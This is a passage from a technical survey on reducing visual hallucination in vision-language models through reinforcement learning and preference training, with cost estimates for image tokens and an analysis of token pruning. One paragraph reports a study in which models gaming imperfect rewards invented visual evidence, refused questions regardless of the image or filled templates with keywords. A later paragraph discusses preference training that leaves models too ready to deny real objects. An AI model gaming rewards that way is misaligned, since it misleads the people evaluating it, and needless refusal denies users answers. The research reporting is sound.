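VPPO builds on DAPO and improves on it by 2.5 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one. The choice of tokens seems to matter. Selecting 40% of them at random gave the smaller model a score of 54.8%, selecting the ones it was least certain about gave 55.7%, and selecting by S alone, without weighting whole answers, gave 57.1%.

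But a token can depend on the image and still be wrong. If the model wrote "five chairs" because it misread the photograph, VPPO concentrates the reward on that error whenever the final answer happens to be right. Conversely, *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that extra weight on visual tokens increases the penalty for correct observations if a later step fails. Its method accounts for how visual tokens differ between right and wrong answers. It beat GSPO, a related algorithm that also credits all tokens equally, by 1.9 to 2.4 points in three models.

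Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, try to find the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer 100 questions 128 times each. In right answers, the model was more certain of tokens that depended more on the image, but in wrong answers it stayed uncertain even about tokens that depended heavily on the image. About 7.6% of the tokens in wrong answers were far from the pattern in right ones. Annotators classed 68.5% of a set of 200 such tokens as perception errors and 18.8% as reasoning errors.

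Their method, TPAE, measures this distance d in standard deviations and lowers a token's advantage if d exceeds 3.03:

new advantage = A + σ(3.03 − d) − 0.5

With A = 1 and d = 4.03, the new advantage is 1 + 0.27 − 0.5 = 0.77. The penalty never exceeds 0.5, so an invented detail in an answer with an advantage of +1 still gains probability, but less than before. If 14 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.38, which the penalty can outweigh. The method also takes its pattern from right answers, so it will barely detect an invented detail that most of them share.

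Adding TPAE to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 43.9% to 47.6%, and adding it to DAPO raised the average from 45.0% to 48.7%. VPPO scored 47.6% in the same tests, about one point below TPAE with DAPO. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, TPAE's gains were 2.3 points over GRPO and 2.5 points over DAPO.

VPPO and TPAE have to process each answer a second time with a masked image. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each answer token's internal vectors with those of the image tokens. Weighting answer tokens by this comparison and by uncertainty raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score by 3.7 points over GRPO but by only 0.5 over DAPO.

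All these gains are in the accuracy of final answers. Better perception could plausibly explain them, but the benchmarks do not count invented details in the reasoning, so we can't tell whether the models hallucinate less.

### Preference pairs for the reasoning

C3PO, a method from Fang and colleagues, addresses the reasoning itself. It first removes the least informative 10% of tokens from the model's own reasoning and fine-tunes the model on the shortened version. Qwen3-VL then uses the image and a reference answer to correct hallucinated sentences in the original reasoning. The corrected reasoning becomes the preferred example and the original becomes a rejected one. The same model writes two more rejected examples, one from a partly masked image and the other after a prompt to rely on what it would expect. The loss has one DPO term for the reasoning alone, another for the reasoning and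 answer together, and an anchor like mDPO's.

In a test where five reasoning models each described 300 photographs, training with C3PO reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object in every model, by 1.7 to 5.4 points (about five to 16 descriptions). Training the same models with RLAIF-V reduced the share in three and increased it in two. C3PO also raised accuracy on AMBER's more than 15,000 yes/no questions by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

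The rate fell most in the model Orsta-R1, from 40.7% to 35.3%. It was 37.3% without the term for the reasoning alone, and 39.7% without the term for the reasoning and answer together. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ordinary DPO on the complete output. The separate reasoning term made a difference of two points, or six descriptions, which could be chance. Orsta-R1's descriptions also became longer, so the improvement did not come from shorter descriptions.

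### Questions without a checkable answer

A program can check an angle against the correct value, but it can't check an open description this way because there is no single right answer. Developers can try to reward visual evidence automatically, but this can lead to reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained against imperfect rewards invented visual evidence, refused questions regardless of what the image showed, or filled a template with keywords. Rewarding models for mentioning certain keywords created new shortcuts like these.

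People can judge which description is more accurate and whether it covers what matters to the user. They can also reward justified doubt, which a check of the final answer usually penalizes. If the policy answers a question about an illegible café sign four times and one guess happens to be right, GRPO gives that guess an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other answers −0.58, even if one of them is that the sign is illegible. An annotator would usually rank that answer above the wrong names.

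Human judgements can also improve training on questions that do have a checkable answer. Pang and colleagues showed 65 volunteers images with statements about them, and five people judged each statement within 20 seconds. Almost everyone noticed when a statement called a cloudy sky clear, but people often missed errors such as the wrong material for a boat. The group then trained models with a penalty for wrong answers:

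penalty = λ × (1 − share of people who judged the statement correctly)

The penalty is 0.6λ if 40% of people were right and zero if everyone was right. The software raises λ when the model makes too many errors that people would miss.

For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, accuracy on statements that people found difficult rose from 32.7% to 56.8% with ordinary DAPO and to 65.1% with the penalty. Ten people looked for errors in 100 false sentences from each model's descriptions. They noticed 70% of the errors from the original model, 60% of those from the model trained with ordinary DAPO, and 77% of those from the model trained with the penalty.

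The fall from 70% to 60% could be chance with so few sentences, or DAPO may have removed many of the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. The difference between 60% and 77% is more convincing, and it matters to anyone who has to check a description against the picture. The human judgements are about the statements, not a particular model's answers, so developers can reuse them when the model changes.

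## What image tokens cost in preference training, and what using fewer does to errors

In a typical preference pair, the image takes up more tokens than the question and answer combined. Every training step processes all the image tokens, although the loss counts only the answer tokens. Some of this computation is repeated, and developers can remove the repetition without changing the result. To save more, they have to give the language model fewer image tokens, and it may then lose the details that the training was meant to protect.

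### The cost of one preference pair

Suppose a language model has 7 billion weights and is given an image of 576 tokens, a question of 50 tokens and two answers of 100 tokens each. Running one token forwards through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass needed for training takes about four more. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy but only runs the reference model forwards, so each token takes about 6 + 2 = 8 operations per weight.

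Each answer normally comes with its own copy of the image and the question. A pair therefore has 2 × (576 + 50 + 100) = 1,452 tokens and costs

1,452 × 8 × 7 × 10⁹ = 8.1 × 10¹³ operations

or 81 trillion. The same pair without the image has 300 tokens and costs 17 trillion, so the image multiplies the cost by 4.8. LLaVA-NeXT, which cuts large images into tiles, uses up to 2,880 image tokens, as Fang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Redundancy, Preserve Essence*, note. At that length the factor is about 20.

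This estimate leaves out the vision encoder, which has only about 0.3 billion weights in LLaVA-1.5, and the comparisons between tokens in attention. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, those comparisons add about 1% at 576 image tokens and 6% at 2,880.

The training is cheap. An A100 GPU can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, one pass over 10,000 such pairs takes a little under two hours and costs about $4 at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with $3,000 for LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 human comparisons.

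Image tokens add more computation when models do the labelling. In RLAIF-V, the judge checks an answer claim by claim, and each check requires the image. If LLaVA-NeXT-34B receives 2,880 image tokens and a 30-token question, one check takes 2 × 34 × 10⁹ × 2,910 operations, or 198 trillion, more than twice as many as training on the finished pair. Software that stores the processed image and reuses it for the other claims avoids most of the repeated computation.

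The software keeps a cache of keys and values, the vectors that later tokens need for attention. *A Glimpse to Compress* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the cache's size as 2 × layers × tokens × width. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, each token takes 0.5 MiB, so a 576-token image takes 288 MiB and a 2,880-token image takes 1.4 GiB. Many newer models let several attention heads share keys and values. If every eight heads share one set, the 576-token image takes 36 MiB.

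DPO training doesn't need this cache, but it has to hold other intermediate results for every token until the backward pass, and image tokens take up most of that memory too.

### Savings that leave the result unchanged

If the reference model's scores are computed in advance, that model doesn't have to be in memory during training, but a single pass over the data takes the same number of operations. Over seven passes, as in RLHF-V, storing the scores reduces the computation per token from 7 × 8 = 56 operations per weight to 7 × 6 + 2 = 44, or by 21%.

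If the encoder is frozen, its output can be stored as well. For LLaVA-1.5, the output is 576 × 1,024 numbers per image, or about 1.1 MiB. Storing it saves less than 2% of the operations in the example, even if the software would otherwise re-encode the image for each answer and each model. Neither kind of stored result can be reused if the software crops or alters the image differently on each pass.

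Sharing the image and the question between the two answers saves far more. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) put the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer into one sequence. A mask stops the rejected answer from attending to the preferred one, and the rejected answer's position numbers restart from the end of the prompt. Each answer then gets the same probability as in a sequence of its own, because the prompt's internal vectors don't depend on what comes after it. The example shrinks from 1,452 tokens to 576 + 50 + 2 × 100 = 826.

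For a prompt of p tokens and answers of c tokens, the ideal speedup is

2(p + c) / (p + 2c)

which is 1.76 here and approaches 2 for very long prompts. Wang and Hegde tested text datasets only, but one of them had similar proportions, with a median length of 775 tokens and prompts about six times as long as the answers. Training on it ran 1.47 times as fast. The mask required slower attention code, and some costs don't shrink with the number of tokens.

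Without sharing, getting a pair down to 826 tokens would require cutting the image from 576 tokens to 263. Sharing saves as much while keeping all 576 image tokens.

Some methods, such as mDPO, also score the preferred answer with a damaged copy of the image. This takes a separate full sequence, because the image usually comes first and damaging it changes the internal vectors of the question and the answer. The two answers to the real image can still share their prompt. The table gives tokens per pair, with compute in trillions of operations in brackets.

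| Pair | Separate sequences | Shared where possible |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 300 (17) | 250 (14) |
| 576 image tokens | 1,452 (81) | 826 (46) |
| 576 image tokens, plus a damaged copy | 2,178 (122) | 1,552 (87) |
| 2,880 image tokens | 6,060 (339) | 3,130 (175) |

Adding the damaged image raises the token count by 50% without sharing and by 88% with sharing. Methods such as SymMPO, which score two answers for each of two images, can share within each image. This gives them the full 43% saving, reducing the count from 2,904 tokens to 1,652.

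### Models in memory and repeated sampling

Training methods also differ in how many models they keep in memory. A frozen model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits. Training the same model takes about 112 GB in a common set-up that uses 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and the optimizer state. The table assumes that all models are the same size.

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
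|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference scores | policy | none | 112 GB |
| PPO | policy, value model | reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a program as judge | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward model | 140 GB |

GRPO needs no reference model if the developers leave out the KL penalty. LoRA reduces all these figures because the optimizer stores state only for the small added matrices. The policy and reference can also share one frozen copy of the original weights, since switching off the added matrices restores the starting model.

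PPO also takes more computation than DPO. For each answer, the policy and value models each use six operations per weight per token, and the reference and reward models each use two. At 16 operations in total, a single answer of 726 tokens takes 81 trillion operations, as much as a whole DPO pair. Generating the answer adds another 10 trillion.

For GRPO with eight answers in separate sequences, the example has 5,808 tokens to train on and takes 325 trillion operations. If the answers share one copy of the image and question, it has 1,426 tokens and takes 80 trillion operations. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) processes the shared part once and lets every answer attend to it. According to *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), computation falls by a factor approaching the number of answers when the prompt is much longer than the answers.

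Putting a large group into one sequence can use too much memory. *PrefixFlow* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore processes the prompt first and keeps its keys and values. It then trains on the answers in ordinary small batches, adds up the gradients for those keys and values, and runs a single backward pass through the prompt. This gives the same result as separate backward passes because the backward pass through the prompt is linear in those gradients.

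Sharing the prompt saves less when the answers are longer. For questions about charts and diagrams, Li and colleagues found that prompts typically had 350 to 640 tokens and answers about 130. When the prompt made up 83% of the sequence, the training step ran up to 4.4 times as fast. In mathematics and programming, long reasoning reduced the prompt to 2% to 8% of the sequence, so there was little to save. If each answer in the example had 1,000 tokens instead of 100, sharing would save only a third. The image would then add just 7% to the computation needed to train without it.

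The model also has to generate the answers, and sharing the prompt in training doesn't speed that up. On a text task with long prompts, PrefixFlow made the model update 6.1 times as fast but the whole run only 1.9 times as fast. Generation is slow for the number of operations it involves because the GPU has to read all the weights and the whole cache for every new token. When the model generates answers about 64 different images at once, the cached images and questions take up 21 GB, more than the 14 GB of weights, so using fewer image tokens would make generation noticeably faster.

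### Ways to use fewer image tokens

Resamplers such as the Q-Former output a fixed number of tokens, and changing that number requires retraining. Most newer methods instead work on a model that is already trained.

Pruning discards some of the image tokens. FastV ranks them by the attention they receive from the last text token and discards the lowest-ranked ones after the second layer. Other methods rank tokens by attention inside the vision encoder. Either way, the top-ranked tokens may all show the same object. Qian, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Messages, Not Tokens* that answering a question about a chart may require a bar, an axis and a tick mark, but ranking tokens individually can keep several that show the bar and lose the tick mark. DivPrune avoids this by choosing tokens that differ from one another.

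Attention can also be a poor guide to which image tokens to keep when the answer is a full sentence. Zeng and colleagues tested PDrop, which prunes by attention in several stages, on questions about text in photographs. It scored 0.753 with a prompt for a brief answer and 0.406 without one, while the unpruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed above 0.92 in both cases. At the start of a sentence such as "The drink on the right is", the model is not yet attending to the part of the label that it will need later. This is a problem for preference training, which often uses long descriptions.

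GlimpsePrune adds a learned token after the question and uses its attention to predict which image tokens matter. The predictor learns from 20,000 questions with marked image regions. On open-ended questions, GlimpsePrune discarded 92.6% of the image tokens on average and matched the original model's accuracy. It keeps under 4% of a document page's tokens when the answer is one line, but a description of the whole image can't rely on such a small region.

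Merging combines discarded tokens with the ones that are kept. Qian and colleagues assign each discarded token to a similar kept token from the same image, then move the kept token's vector towards a weighted average of its group. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 97.8% of its average score with 80.2% fewer image tokens. Merging preserves more information than deletion, but it can blur small differences, as averaging neighbouring patches does.

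The number of tokens left at the end doesn't determine the saving. Qian and colleagues count the work of the layers as

pN + (L − p)K

where N tokens pass through the first p of L layers and K tokens through the rest. If FastV keeps 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens after layer 2 of 32, the layers do 17% of the original work on image tokens, not 11%. GlimpsePrune prunes about two thirds of the way through the model. It therefore saves only about 30% of the work of reading the image, although it removes almost all of the image's cache before the answer begins.

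Another approach is to fetch detail on demand. *AdaptVision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first shows the model a quarter-resolution copy of the image, so a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel image takes about 670 tokens instead of 2,678. The model then answers or requests a crop from the original, and it learns this choice through reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 point, or 0.9 if the model used a crop. GPT-4o checks whether the crop contains the relevant information, and the model loses points for crops larger than necessary.

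With these rewards alone, the model would gain by guessing from the blurred copy. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract 0.1 points from a correct direct answer if fewer than a fifth of the correct answers in its group were direct. For example, if one of eight sampled answers is right without a crop and five are right with one, the direct answer was probably lucky and scores 0.9, like the five that used a crop. Even with this penalty, a lucky guess scores far more than a wrong answer or an admission that the text is illegible.

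### What fewer tokens do to errors

Researchers usually promote a pruning method by the share of average accuracy it preserves. Fang and colleagues, for example, report 96.3% for LLaVA-1.5 with 64 tokens. An average can hide large losses on particular tasks, as UniPruneBench shows. This benchmark, published by Peng and colleagues in November 2025, applies ten pruning methods to three model families. The table shows scores for InternVL3-8B keeping a third of its image tokens.

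| Tokens kept | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.3 | 49.8 |
| A third, random, before the language model | 88.6 | 37.3 |
| A third, random, after layer 2 | 89.7 | 41.1 |
| A third, FastV | 90.2 | 43.0 |
| A third, DivPrune | 90.1 | 44.1 |
| A third, G-Prune | 90.1 | 46.9 |

Randomly pruning image tokens before the language model lowered the POPE score by 1.9% but the HallusionBench score by 25.2%. The common objects in POPE questions usually cover many patches, so some of their tokens remain after pruning. HallusionBench questions are about edited charts and maps, where the answer may depend on a few patches. The better pruning methods reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

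Using fewer image tokens also made reading text less accurate. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only a third of its tokens, chosen by DivPrune, its score on the text-reading benchmark OCRBench fell from 78.3 to 65.4, while its POPE score fell only from 87.5 to 84.3. Run time fell proportionally less than the number of tokens. When InternVL3-8B kept only a ninth of its tokens, a benchmark run took 469 seconds instead of 761.

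Some research from 2026 nevertheless finds that pruning image tokens reduces hallucination. *SeeMe* reports this for pruning in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, as long as the model keeps enough tokens. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) suggest that image tokens that fit the text poorly disturb the model. They remove the tokens that receive the least attention from the later part of the prompt, at a layer chosen on separate validation data. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

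| Method | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | HallusionBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 23.4 | 59.7 |
| FastV | 22.6 | 53.5 |
| Average pooling | 20.3 | 59.1 |
| PDrop | 16.9 | 56.5 |
| VTW | 14.6 | 43.5 |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 15.4 | 60.5 |

VTW, which removes all image tokens partway through the model, had the fewest descriptions with invented objects and by far the worst score on HallusionBench. It may have mentioned fewer objects overall, but the main results don't include coverage. Gu and colleagues' own method has the advantage of not lowering the HallusionBench score, though the 0.8-point rise is small enough to be chance. Its OCRBench score fell from 861 to 753. With LLaVA-OneVision, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell only from 28.6% to 25.4%, and HallusionBench accuracy dropped by almost a point.

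Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, studied what happens when pruning removes the evidence for an answer. They took POPE questions about objects that were present, used outlines of the objects to see which tokens covered them, and pruned LLaVA-1.5-7B to 64 or 128 tokens with seven methods. In 4,557 cases, the object lost all its tokens. Accuracy in these cases was 17%, compared with 59% for the unpruned model on the same questions, but average confidence (the probability the model gave its answer) was 0.82, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.80. In one case, a bus filled much of the picture, but the model denied with 0.96 confidence that there was one.

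Tan and colleagues confirmed the cause by putting tokens back. For questions where FastV had removed the object's tokens, they replaced up to eight of the kept tokens with tokens from the object, and accuracy rose from 5.0% to 64.6%. When the replacements came from elsewhere in the image, accuracy was 5.2%. The software deletes pruned tokens without leaving a placeholder, so the model has no direct sign that part of the image is missing.

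The pruning method makes a large difference. With 64 tokens, FastV removed the object completely in 31% of these questions, while methods that keep varied tokens did so in 1% to 7%. With FastV, 24% of the answers the model gave with at least 0.9 confidence were wrong, compared with 5.7% without pruning. Newer and larger models also lost objects. When FastV kept 11% of the tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model lost the object in 52% of the questions and answered only 18% of those correctly.

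These results fit with the lower hallucination rates, because the two groups counted different errors. When Tan and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions, pruning to 64 tokens by attention reduced the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned from 77% to between 51% and 65%. The share of its mentions that were hallucinated hardly changed, from 25% to 24%. When pruning kept varied tokens instead, the model still mentioned 72% to 76% of the real objects, and slightly more of its mentions were hallucinated, at 27% to 28%. If an object loses its tokens, the model mostly leaves it out of a description, which CHAIR doesn't count as an error. But when a yes/no question asks about that object, the model confidently and wrongly denies that it is there.

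A model's confidence can still help decide when to use more tokens, if pruning has kept the evidence. Tan and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 answer from 64 varied image tokens, then answer again with all 576 if its confidence was below a threshold. They set the threshold so that no more than 2% of answers should differ from the unpruned model's. On POPE, this used 36% of the usual input tokens and cut the running time from 477 to 207 seconds. With the tokens FastV kept, it used 105% of the usual input tokens, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. On GQA's open questions, even the better pruning methods needed 72% to 80%.

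### Feedback at one resolution and use at another

A developer may collect feedback on full-size images and later deploy the model with fewer tokens to save money. The nearest evidence on how this affects hallucination comes from supervised fine-tuning, where Liu and colleagues found that hallucination fell significantly when they raised LLaVA-1.5's input from 336 to 448 pixels. They concluded that a model learns to hallucinate when too much of its training text describes details finer than its input can show. The 448-pixel input has 1,024 image tokens, which would make the example pair 62% more expensive.

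Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar effect with a stronger teacher. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,500 to 10,000 detailed descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's F1 on POPE fell below the original 85.9% and kept falling as they added data, and it invented more objects on AMBER. In one example, the teacher's description includes a computer mouse and a floor lamp, while the trained model's includes a mirror and a poster that aren't in the image. The teacher and student differ in more than resolution, so this result supports the general argument about details the model can't see, but not a specific claim about image size.

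None of these experiments collected feedback at one resolution and tested the model at another, so the effects on preference training can only be inferred. A model rewarded for reading café signs in full-size images may keep naming the cafés when it receives smaller images in which the letters have merged. Conversely, a model that learned from small images to call such signs illegible may decline to read a sign it could make out in a larger image.

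Pruning image tokens after preference training could also make a model too cautious. Training against hallucination often makes models answer "no" more readily and mention fewer objects, and removing an object's tokens also makes a model more likely to deny or omit that object. A model that seemed only slightly cautious with all its image tokens might therefore miss many real objects after pruning. This too is an inference, because the pruning experiments did not compare models before and after preference training.

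*VisualDeltas* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows one safe way to use two resolutions. The model answers each question twice, once from the original image and once from a copy with a tenth of its width and height. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first answer to the second, using only the original image as input, which is also what the model receives in use. Training on pairs from GQA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on that benchmark from 40.0% to 43.4%, or to 47.5% when only pairs with a correct first answer and a wrong second one were kept. Answers from the small copies tended to be longer as well as less accurate, so the model may have partly learned to write less.

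The cautious choice is to sample answers, collect judgements and train with the same resolution and pruning method that the deployed model will use. Annotators can check whether a statement is true against the full-size photograph, but they need the resized copy to judge whether the model's input had enough detail to support it. If customers can choose the number of image tokens, the training data should include answers from each setting, and the developer should measure hallucination, coverage and the ability to read small text separately at each one.
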